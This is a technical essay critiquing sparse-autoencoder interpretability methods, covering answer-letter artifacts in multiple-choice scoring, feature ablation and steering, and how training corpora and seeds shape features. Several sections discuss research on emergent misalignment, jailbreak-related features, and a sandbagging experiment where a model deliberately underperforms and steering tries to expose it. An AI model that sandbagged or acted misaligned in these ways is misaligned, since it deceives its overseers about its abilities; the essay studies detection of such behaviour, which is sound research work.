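The "A" feature and the error feature both have a letter score of 0.5 and a permutation score of 0.4, so these two scores can't distinguish a feature the audit should remove from a perfect error feature. Grouping the original activations by the letter the model chose would separate them, with an η² of 1 for the "A" feature and 0.36 for the error feature. The error feature's η² is above zero because all of this model's errors are "A" answers.

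### Errors that depend on the order

The error feature in this example has a permutation score above zero only because the model answers correctly in one order and incorrectly in the others. The more often that happens, the more a true error feature looks like an artifact.

Models of this size often change their answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions, moving every option through every position. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 54.7% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 31.2%, and two commercial models on 20% to 23%. Some changes were from one wrong option to another, which wouldn't affect an error feature. But Llama's accuracy was 59%, close to the 60% that Gemma 3 4B reached on MMLU in the audit, so a good error feature in Gemma may well vary with option order on many questions.

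Such variation doesn't have to involve a favoured letter. When Hanna and Feng prompted Llama to reason before answering, it still changed its answer on 53.3% of the questions, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. In a model like that, an error feature could have a low letter score and a high permutation score, and the maximum rule would reject it for the permutation score alone.

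*One Bias Score, Two Factors* makes a similar separation for answers. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices is exactly the share of questions on which its answer changes, multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. The audit's scores combine in much the same way:

permutation score × letter score = share of all variation that follows the gold letter

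For both features in the example above, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The product is useful because the letter score alone ignores the size of an effect. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on difficult questions and 0 on easy ones, plus 0.1 on every question when the gold letter is A. Only this trivial 0.1 changes between orders, and it follows the letter on every question, so the letter score is 1, but the product would be close to zero.

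The text score has a similar problem. In the earlier example of a model that gets 60% of biology questions and 20% of law questions wrong, a perfect error feature would have an η² of about 0.17 with subject because the errors are concentrated in biology. The score measures whether activation is related to subject, but not whether the feature still predicts errors within each subject. It also compares η² with unsquared correlations, although η² is on the scale of a squared correlation. As a result, a correlation of 0.3 with text length, which explains 9% of the variation, counts for more than a category with an η² of 0.25, which explains 25%.

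### Where the scores have nothing to measure

The letter and permutation scores are uninformative for features measured on the question itself. Activations there are the same whatever the order of the answer options, so both scores are zero for every feature, apart from rounding errors. The percentiles of these scores then depend on how the software handles ties, or on the rounding errors. This affects the 56 of the 300 shortlisted features whose strongest evidence came from the question.

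Letters can also return in the last step of the selection, from 300 features to 55, because it uses the logits of answer letters. Take a feature that responds to certain questions equally in every order, and whose decoder direction raises the logit of "A" by 1 and leaves the other letters alone. It pushes towards the correct answer when the gold letter is A, and towards the strongest wrong answer when that is A. If the first happens on 25% of prompts and the second on 40%, because the model favours "A", the average push is

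0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15

The feature only promotes "A", although it seems to promote wrong answers. Its letter and permutation scores are both zero because its activation never changes with the order of the answer options. Those scores measure what activates a feature, and this feature is connected to the letter only through its effect on the output.

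## Testing suspected features by changing them

A feature that passes the audit's screen is still only correlated with errors. To find out whether it affects the answer, a researcher can change its activation and run the model again. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and steering raises it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' formula covers both:

r′ = r + (τ − a)d

Here r is the residual stream at one token, a is the feature's activation there, d is its decoder direction and τ is the activation the researcher wants. τ is 0 for ablation and a + λσ for steering, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation across prompts and λ is the strength.

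Changing a feature can show whether it influences an answer or merely accompanies it, but this isn't enough to determine what the feature represents. For example, a feature that promotes the letter "A" will strongly affect a multiple-choice answer, whatever the question is about.

Suppose a researcher steers with two features on two-option questions. One feature adds 1 to the logit of "A", and the other adds 1 to the logit of the correct letter. The table shows the change in the margin.

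| | Promotes "A" | Promotes the correct letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gold letter A | +1 | +1 |
| Gold letter B | −1 | +1 |
| Average change | 0 | +1 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1 |

The absolute change is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. Counting only corrected answers isn't enough either, because promoting "A" corrects some wrong "B" answers but spoils some right ones. A researcher has to count the spoiled answers too.

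### Direct logit attribution

Running the model again for every feature is slow, so researchers often start with an estimate called direct logit attribution (DLA). It is HalluSAE's score with the sign reversed, and it estimates a feature's direct contribution to the margin:

DLA = a × d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

As before, the u vectors are the ones the model uses to calculate the two letters' logits. A positive value favours the correct answer.

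DLA counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers, so it favours letter features. Suppose a letter feature has an activation of 4, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "A" and −0.1 with the vector for "B". If A is correct and B is the strongest rival, the feature's DLA is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A feature for a fact about photosynthesis might have an activation of 10 but a direction that favours "A" over "B" by only 0.01. Its DLA is 0.1, even if later layers depend on that fact to select carbon dioxide.

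Nourbakhsh and colleagues used direct logit attribution (DLA) to narrow their shortlist from 300 features to 55. They counted a feature as favouring the correct or the wrong answer only if it did so in at least 75% of comparable settings, but they also kept some features with large contributions in both directions. A feature that responds to an answer letter shows this mixed pattern when the correct answer moves between letters, although the earlier artifact screen should have removed the most obvious cases.

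### Editing the screened features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then edited one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set its activation to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen active features and with features from their adapted version of HalluSAE.

| Where they edited | Features | Average absolute change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
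|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Screened | 0.187 | 0.189% | 0.158% |
| Question and options | Random | 0.146 | 0.058% | 0.089% |
| Last prompt token | Screened | 0.154 | 0.159% | 0.723% |
| Last prompt token | Random | 0.237 | 0.347% | 0.462% |
| Last prompt token | HalluSAE | 1.760 | 0.332% | 0.420% |

Changing the screened features on the text of the question and options moved the margin further and corrected more wrong answers than changing random features. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. At the last prompt token, changing the screened features moved the margin less than changing random ones.

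Even in the question and options, editing the screened features did not help correct errors. The 41,280 edits corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. The margin rose by an average of 0.002 for edits to the question and fell by 0.005 for edits to the options, so shifts towards and away from the correct answer almost cancelled out.

The screened features' advantage in corrections also shrinks when counted by combinations of a feature and a prompt instead of by individual edits. Each combination went through five edits. The screened features made 35 corrections in only 14 combinations, mostly by correcting the same few prompts repeatedly, while the random features made eight corrections in eight combinations. Screened features therefore made corrections in 0.17% of their combinations, compared with 0.14% for random features.

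When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the margin comparison for edit size and other differences, the gap between screened and random features fell from 0.041 to 0.021, with an interval that includes zero. The gap remained clear only for edits to the options, at 0.049. The block of options contains the letter labels as well as the answers.

The direction of the effects was also unstable. When the template or the order of the options changed, the screened features were not detectably more consistent than random ones in whether they raised or lowered the margin. A feature that supports correct answers should move the margin the same way every time. A letter feature's effect should reverse when the correct answer changes letter, but not when only the template changes. The effects also varied across templates, so letters are probably not the whole explanation.

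### Why the HalluSAE features moved the margin so far

The HalluSAE features moved the margin about 11 times as far as the screened features and seven times as far as the random ones, but with no detectable gain in corrections. Part of the gap may come from measuring steering in standard deviations. For example, if two features have an activation of 5 whenever they are active, but one is active on 58% of prompts and the other on 0.13% (the medians for HalluSAE and screened features), their standard deviations are about 2.5 and 0.18, counting inactive prompts as zeros. Raising each by four standard deviations adds 9.9 to the first feature and 0.7 to the second.

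The large changes in margin also had little effect on probabilities. Editing a HalluSAE feature changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 for a screened feature and 0.4 for a random one. This can happen when the model is already confident. With two options, reducing a margin from 7 to 5.24 lowers the probability of the correct letter only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

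### Removing the features of an isolated letter

Letter features can also inflate the measured effect of ablating a whole group of features. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning draws on the same features as its direct answer. They ran each question with and without written reasoning and recorded the features active at the answer position. They then ablated the features active in both runs and measured Δp, the drop in the probability of the model's answer.

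They included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. In three of their four datasets the answer is a letter, so a feature that represents the upcoming answer letter would probably be active in both runs and be placed in the shared group, even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

To test whether the effect of ablation came from features that encode the answer letter, Wang and colleagues gave the model each letter from A to D on its own and recorded which features became active. On the exam questions, they then ablated either all the features active when the model answers directly or all of those except the letter's features. Retention is the drop in probability (Δp) from the second ablation divided by the drop from the first. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, mean retention was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The lowest value was 0.981, for Llama-3.1-8B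 on the logic test LogiQA. They conclude that Δp reflects reasoning and not the encoding of the answer.

The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a feature that promotes a letter as the answer may be inactive when the model reads that letter in isolation. An isolated "A" can also be read as the English article. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly as both. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. One late feature strongly promoted the word "hair", although none of the tokens that activated it most were forms of that word.

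High retention also doesn't mean that the spared features have no effect. If ablating 100 features reduces the answer's probability almost to zero, ablating 95 of them may do the same, even if ablating the other five alone would have a large effect.

A second control in the same study shows this kind of overlap. Wang and colleagues found features that were in the shared group on more than 90% of questions and that might reflect the exam format. The table gives two of their results.

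| Features ablated | Δp, Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Easy | Δp, Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| All shared features | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| All except the common ones | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Only the common ones | 0.83 | 0.13 |

For Gemma, ablating only the common features produced 94% of the full drop, even though retention was 0.69, which seems to leave those features responsible for less than a third of the effect. For Llama, retention was 0.30, which means much of the effect came from features that were active on nearly every question. Retention was 1.00 for both Qwen3 models on every dataset. The 15 values in the paper's table average 0.82, although its text gives 87%.

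Both controls could miss a feature for answering "A". It might be inactive on an isolated "A", and it would be active on roughly a quarter of the questions, well below the 90% threshold. A stricter test would ablate only the features whose decoder directions promote answer letters.

### Steering scores from two-option questions

Some researchers use multiple-choice answers to measure whether steering changes a behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a search for features behind emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on bad medical advice. In each layer studied, they selected the 200 features whose directions best matched the resulting change in activations at the last prompt token.

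It then steered the model with each feature on 32 two-option questions. In one question, about a lost wallet, option A is keeping the cash and option B is returning it. A feature's score was the largest change in the probability of the misaligned answer across steering strengths that left at least half of the total probability on the valid answer letters.

The post doesn't report how often the misaligned option was A, or whether each question was tested with the options in both orders. It does acknowledge in a footnote that a feature promoting "A" could have a large effect while being unrelated to misalignment. As with pairs of answers that differ only in the letter, this effect averages out only if the misaligned option is A half the time. If it is A on 24 of the 32 questions, a feature that moves 10 percentage points of probability from "B" to "A" on every question makes the misaligned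 answer 5 points more likely on average.

Balancing the options works only if the researcher averages over questions before choosing the best steering strength. If they choose a strength separately for each question, a feature for the letter A would score highly on every question, because raising it favours the misaligned answer when that answer is A, and lowering it favours the misaligned answer when that answer is B. The post doesn't specify the order of these steps.

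The project also tested ten selected features per model on free text, where there are no answer letters to promote. It ablated the features in a single layer, collected 64 answers to each of eight open questions, and had another language model grade the answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly, though not to zero, and the answers remained coherent. This is much better evidence than the multiple-choice scores, although the post doesn't report the effect of ablating ten random features. The multiple-choice scores had helped to choose the layer and the features, so any letter bias in those scores could have caused the project to overlook better candidates.

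### Sandbagging and the level of guessing

In the sandbagging experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered 58.6% of the 1,000 questions correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when told to underperform. They measured how much of the lost accuracy steering restored as

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a blog post about the same experiment, gives the best results. The last column of this table follows from the formula.

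| Intervention | Original group | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering "Random selection probability word problems" | Unrelated | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Lowering "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" | Sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Raising "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" | Unrelated | 21.8% | 25.0% |
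| Telling the model that it is in deployment | Not a feature | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy, which counts as a recovery of 21.9%. A feature that made the model answer "A" every time would do about as well if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so even the best feature did not clearly beat guessing. Steering may only have disrupted the model's attempts to avoid correct answers. The statement about deployment recovered far more than guessing could explain.

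Nguyen and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 best combinations of feature and steering strength used features related to sandbagging, deception, test awareness or multiple-choice answering. The emoticon feature accounts for the other two, and the feature for probability problems was the best of all. The total of 12 is correct only if the probability feature is counted with the multiple-choice features, although the researchers had selected it as an unrelated control. They acknowledge that steering may just have added "more targeted noise".

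Random directions would be a better control than a few features with unrelated labels. A 2026 blog post, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, used 24 random directions of the same length as the direction being tested. It describes steering a sandbagging Llama-3.1-8B on 300 multiple-choice questions, using a direction for evaluation awareness that came from average activations rather than an SAE. At layer 24, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, as much as the best improvement in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but the change had the wrong sign and was indistinguishable from the effect of random directions. At layer 12, the main layer for the test, the change was 1.8 points, also no larger than expected by chance. The two experiments used different models and methods, so this result doesn't explain Nguyen and colleagues' result, but it shows why a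 change of that size needs a random baseline.

### Choosing features by their effect on a completion

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that selects features by their estimated effect on a whole written answer. The model's loss L is the negative log-probability of that answer. For each feature and each prompt token, the method estimates how much L would rise if the activation along the feature's direction returned to its average:

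attribution = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

Here x is the activation at the token, x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of L with respect to x. If the activation along d is 4 above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.5, the attribution is 2. A direction scores highly only if it is both unusually active and influential. Unlike DLA, this estimate includes effects that pass through later layers. The estimate can be poor when the gradient changes between the actual activation and the average.

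To focus on a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract their attributions. Both answers share the prompt's activations, so a feature must make one answer more likely than the other to rank highly. A subject feature therefore can't rank highly just because the two groups contain different subjects.

Researchers tested the attribution method on 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution difference and had GPT-5 grade the new written answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 features with the greatest difference in activation, and the average change was larger. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution,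 because the activation differences came from comparing two models, while the attribution differences came from pairs of answers by one model.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, larger increases than any other feature tested produced. Steering with it also produced aggressive and inflammatory writing, but the passages that activated it most were political arguments, so a researcher who labelled it from those passages might have called it a politics feature. It can influence both behaviours but isn't specific to either, so "misalignment" would also be a misleading name.

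The method's advantage depends on using written answers. If the two answers were just "A" and "B", the difference between their log-probabilities would equal the difference between their logits, and features that promote letters would again rank highly.

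## How the autoencoder's training corpus shapes the features it learns

A researcher can score or edit only the features that an SAE has learned, and those depend on its training corpus, the text whose activations it learned to reconstruct. A model may represent uncertainty, a legal subject and the coming answer letter at once, but its SAE may have separate features for only some of them. If the SAE has features for law but none for uncertainty, a search for uncertainty features can return only features for law and whatever else differs between the two groups being compared. Any clusters that researchers build from these features have the same gaps.

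### What a feature is worth

The researcher fixes the number of features before training, so patterns in the text compete for them. The SAE loss gives a rough price for each place. Suppose a pattern adds a vector of length a to the activation, at right angles to every other direction in the dictionary. If no feature represents it, the squared error is a² each time the pattern occurs. If a feature does, its best activation is a − λ/2, as in Ma and colleagues' theorem, and the remaining error and penalty add up to λa − λ²/4. The difference is (a − λ/2)², so for a pattern that occurs on a share p of tokens,

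average saving per token = p × (a − λ/2)²

A strong pattern saves more each time, and a common one saves more often. Take a strong pattern that occurs on 1 in 10 million tokens of a 400-million-token corpus, which is 40 occurrences. It competes with a much weaker pattern that occurs on 1 in 10,000 tokens. With λ = 0.4, the totals are:

| Pattern | Strength a | Occurrences | Saving each time | Total saving |
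|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and rare | 1.0 | 40 | 0.64 | 26 |
| Weak and common | 0.3 | 40,000 | 0.01 | 400 |
| Strong, made 100 times as common | 1.0 | 4,000 | 0.64 | 2,560 |

If the SAE has room for only one more feature, it does better to represent the weak pattern until the strong one becomes about 16 times as common. Even to make the strong pattern 100 times as common, the researcher has to replace only about a million tokens, or 0.25% of the corpus, if each extra occurrence comes in a 250-token passage.

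Training adds a further difficulty for rare patterns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on batches of 8,192 tokens and counted a feature as dead after more than 20 consecutive inactive batches. A pattern on 1 in 10 million tokens turns up about once in 1,200 batches, so a feature for it would count as dead nearly all the time. Their training procedure pushes dead features towards whatever error remains in the current batch, which would probably pull the rare pattern's feature away from that pattern. A pattern on 1 in 100,000 tokens turns up about once in 12 batches, so its feature would count as dead much less often.

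### How common a concept has to be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency in the training data relates to whether an SAE has a feature for it. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To check whether an SAE had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically named the concept.

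The largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more common a concept was in the text, the more likely it was to have a feature. A concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

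This rule applies to the example above. The first two rows of the next table extrapolate the rule to much smaller dictionaries, on the assumption that all their features are alive.

| Live features | Approximate threshold | Pattern on 1 in 10 million tokens | Pattern on 1 in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 in 33,000 | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 131,072 | 1 in 131,000 | Unlikely | Borderline |
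| About 1 million | 1 in 1 million | Unlikely | Likely |
| About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | Unlikely | Likely |
| About 12 million | 1 in 12 million | Borderline | Likely |

Making the pattern 100 times as common therefore helps a large dictionary more than a small one. The threshold is also gradual, so some concepts below it get a feature and some above it don't.

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on a mixture very similar to the model's own pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the SAE's corpus or in the model's for the SAE to learn a feature for it. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to hold the model fixed and change only the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues also counted concepts by searching for single words, which works for "rhubarb" but not for hesitation or the answer letter the model is about to give.

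### What happens to a pattern without a feature

An autoencoder can still reconstruct a pattern that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A researcher who ranks features one at a time would find two vague candidates instead of one precise one.

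An SAE can mix one feature into another when the two are correlated in its training corpus. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with known true features. When one feature tended to occur with four others, the SAE mixed part of that feature's direction into theirs. When the feature tended to be absent where the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative part, and when there was no correlation, it kept them separate. If a model often hesitates and answers "A" on the same questions, an SAE trained on many such questions might learn a hesitation feature whose decoder direction includes part of the direction for "A".

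In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied an even narrower corpus. They trained one set of SAEs on ordinary web text and another only on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". With the SAEs trained on this task, they could change what the model represented, such as a name, by editing fewer features than with the web-text SAEs. But the task-trained SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two properties that mattered for the task, even when the other was just slightly weaker. They call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in artificial data.

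An exam corpus has the same repetitive structure as these sentences. At the last prompt token, the answer letter may well be a stronger signal than hesitation. If occlusion works the same way there, an SAE trained on exam questions could learn good features for the letters and none for hesitation. So a narrow corpus gives the SAE more capacity for patterns that are rare elsewhere, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn a feature for the behaviour being studied.

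### Web text against chat

In 2024, interpretability researchers ran a controlled test of how the training corpus affects an SAE's features, using a small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens from the same layer with the same settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat format so that both corpora would contain the special formatting tokens.

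Each SAE explained more of the variance in activations on its own kind of text:

| Training corpus | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These gaps of six or seven percentage points are modest, but the gap was much larger for refusing harmful requests. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. The researchers calculated this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, at the last prompt token. They then ranked each SAE's features by how much their activations differed between the two groups, and tried to rebuild the direction from the highest-ranked ones. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

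The top three features show how a confound can fill the gap:

| Rank | Chat SAE: where the feature is active | Web-text SAE: where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request | Formatting tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| 2 | The same, often for sexual content | Line breaks and some formatting tokens, often in text related to chemistry |
| 3 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |

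Anyone naming the web-text features from this ranking would have labelled a feature for line breaks in chemistry texts "refusal". The researchers attribute this to the Pile, which contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. Consistent with this, the web-text feature closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in a request. It seems to cover harm in general, with refusal merged into it.

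Two more SAEs were trained on the base version of Qwen, which hadn't been trained as a chatbot, to compare the effects of training text and model version. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. For this direction, the corpus mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained only on users' requests, about 100 million tokens with no replies, also did better than the web-text SAE.

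The test covers one behaviour in one model of half a billion parameters, with a single SAE per corpus. It doesn't include a wider web-text SAE, which might have had a refusal feature according to Templeton and colleagues' rule. Another training run on the same text would have produced somewhat different features, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

### Training mixes in studies of misalignment

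Two studies of emergent misalignment made opposite choices of corpus. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained their SAE for GPT-4o only on a sample of the model's pretraining data, because they expected the representations behind the effect to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the finished chat model. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly replicated the work on Llama and Qwen. This second team wanted chat data because they expected the effect to depend on the model's role as an assistant.

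| | OpenAI study | Open-weight replication |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 100% | About 70% |
| Chat | None | About 30% |
| Examples of misaligned answers and code | None | About 0.5% |
| Features | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Training tokens | About 100 billion | 500 million |

Both studies found features that were strongly active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules by giving it another persona. Chat data is evidently not essential for learning such features. But the OpenAI dictionary was 16 times as large as the replication's and was trained on about 200 times as much text, so it could learn much rarer patterns. The replication got similar features from a small dictionary by making the relevant text more common in its corpus. Misaligned examples made up 0.5% of that corpus, or about 2.5 million tokens, which is plenty by the arithmetic above.

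In a small test of the replication's data mix, the researchers trained three more SAEs on one layer of Llama, using only pretraining text, only chat, or the same mix without the misaligned examples. The SAE trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer features related to misalignment. Chat data worked well even without misaligned examples, perhaps because the chat collection already includes many jailbreak attempts.

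The researchers describe this result as preliminary. They trained one SAE per mix, and one of their measures was steering on the two-option questions, where a feature that promotes "A" can score highly. If the chat SAE happened to have more such features, it would look better at finding misalignment.

The text used to label features is a separate choice from the training corpus. In the replication, Claude labelled each feature from eight chat passages and eight pretraining passages, while the public pages for the same features show only pretraining passages. A feature for jailbreak prompts could look like a feature for villains in fiction to someone who sees only the pretraining passages.

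### Web-text dictionaries on chat models

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the corpus matters less than these comparisons suggest. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 features on ordinary text, using the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths each. They then measured the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain as they changed first the text and then the model.

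Moving from ordinary text to chat raised the unexplained share by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. SAEs trained on the chat models with chat data did about 9 points better than the transferred ones. The Qwen models lost very little at any step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

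To test whether this result arises only because the base and chat versions have nearly the same activations, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two clearly differed, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations with less error than using the base model's activations in their place, but the two versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. They conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift.

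They also tried to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from the features ranked highest by activity in the chat model. The cosine similarity to the true direction was 0.10 with one feature, 0.30 with eight and 0.51 with 64. Removing even this partial 64-feature version from the model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true direction did.

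This result is compatible with the 2024 comparison. In both cases, an SAE trained on ordinary text captured some of the refusal direction, but spread it over dozens of features. A researcher can still edit the behaviour with a weighted combination of those features, but can't rely on the labels of the top three to explain it.

Average reconstruction is also a poor way to detect a missing feature. If an SAE completely fails on a pattern that occurs on 1 in 10 million tokens, the variance it explains falls by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. An SAE can therefore transfer well by this measure and still lack a feature for the behaviour under study.

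### Another seed, another set of features

Two SAEs trained on different corpora would learn different features even if the corpus had no effect, because the features depend on the initial weights, which are set by a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

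Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features, and 42% on Pythia 160M, where the SAEs were smaller. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Rarely active features were the least likely to be shared.

Many of the unshared features had good labels, and the examples that Paulo and Belrose printed include some tied to legal subject matter. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, one for articles and other common words in formal legal language, and one for abbreviated places in legal citations. Their closest partners in the other SAE responded to word fragments or punctuation. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a legal feature could contaminate an "uncertainty"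 cluster with one seed and be absent with another.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same effect on a larger scale, with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for its decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The type of SAE made a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
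|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any activation below it to zero. These figures are more encouraging than 30%, partly because GPT-2 is smaller and the test uses only decoder directions. They also make the 2024 comparison of web text and chat more credible, because it used ReLU SAEs, the most stable type, and a different seed would probably not have reversed such a large gap.

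The unstable features had less influence on the model's predictions than the stable ones and were more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Features for formatting and word fragments may therefore be among the least reproducible candidates in a ranking. Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to differ in how they divide that region into features.

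A high label score does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still scored highly for their labels, but few of them reappeared with another seed.

Seed dependence in the SAE is different from variation in the model under study. The open-weight replication repeated the harmful training of Llama with three seeds, using the same SAE each time. Of the top 200 features in each run, 145 appeared in all three. This overlap suggests that the ranking is fairly stable across model training runs, but a newly trained SAE might have produced different features to rank.

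### How much text, and which tokens

The amount of text has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose, they counted how many features had a match in the reference. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

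| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each one.) The SAEs trained on less text reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction again doesn't mean that two SAEs have the same features. In one matched pair, a feature for medical words such as "cancer" corresponded to a reference feature for mathematical expressions and code. The figures may even overstate how similar the SAEs are. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, which could make their features more alike.

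The features an SAE learns also depend on which tokens it is trained on, even within the same text. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation least like those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the second method selected activations that were 29% larger on average. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but language models could describe their features more accurately in 79% of the comparisons. Two groups could therefore get different dictionaries from the same documents if only one of them filtered the tokens.

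A comparison of corpora needs a baseline from SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds. If two web-text SAEs share only 30% of their features, and a web-text SAE and an exam SAE share 28%, nearly all of the difference between the web-text and exam SAEs comes from the seed.

### Exam text and answer letters

No published experiment seems to vary the share of exam questions, or of a single subject, in an SAE's training corpus and count the resulting letter or subject features. The closest is *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), which trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. More than 99% of the questions were multiple-choice, mostly from medical entrance exams.

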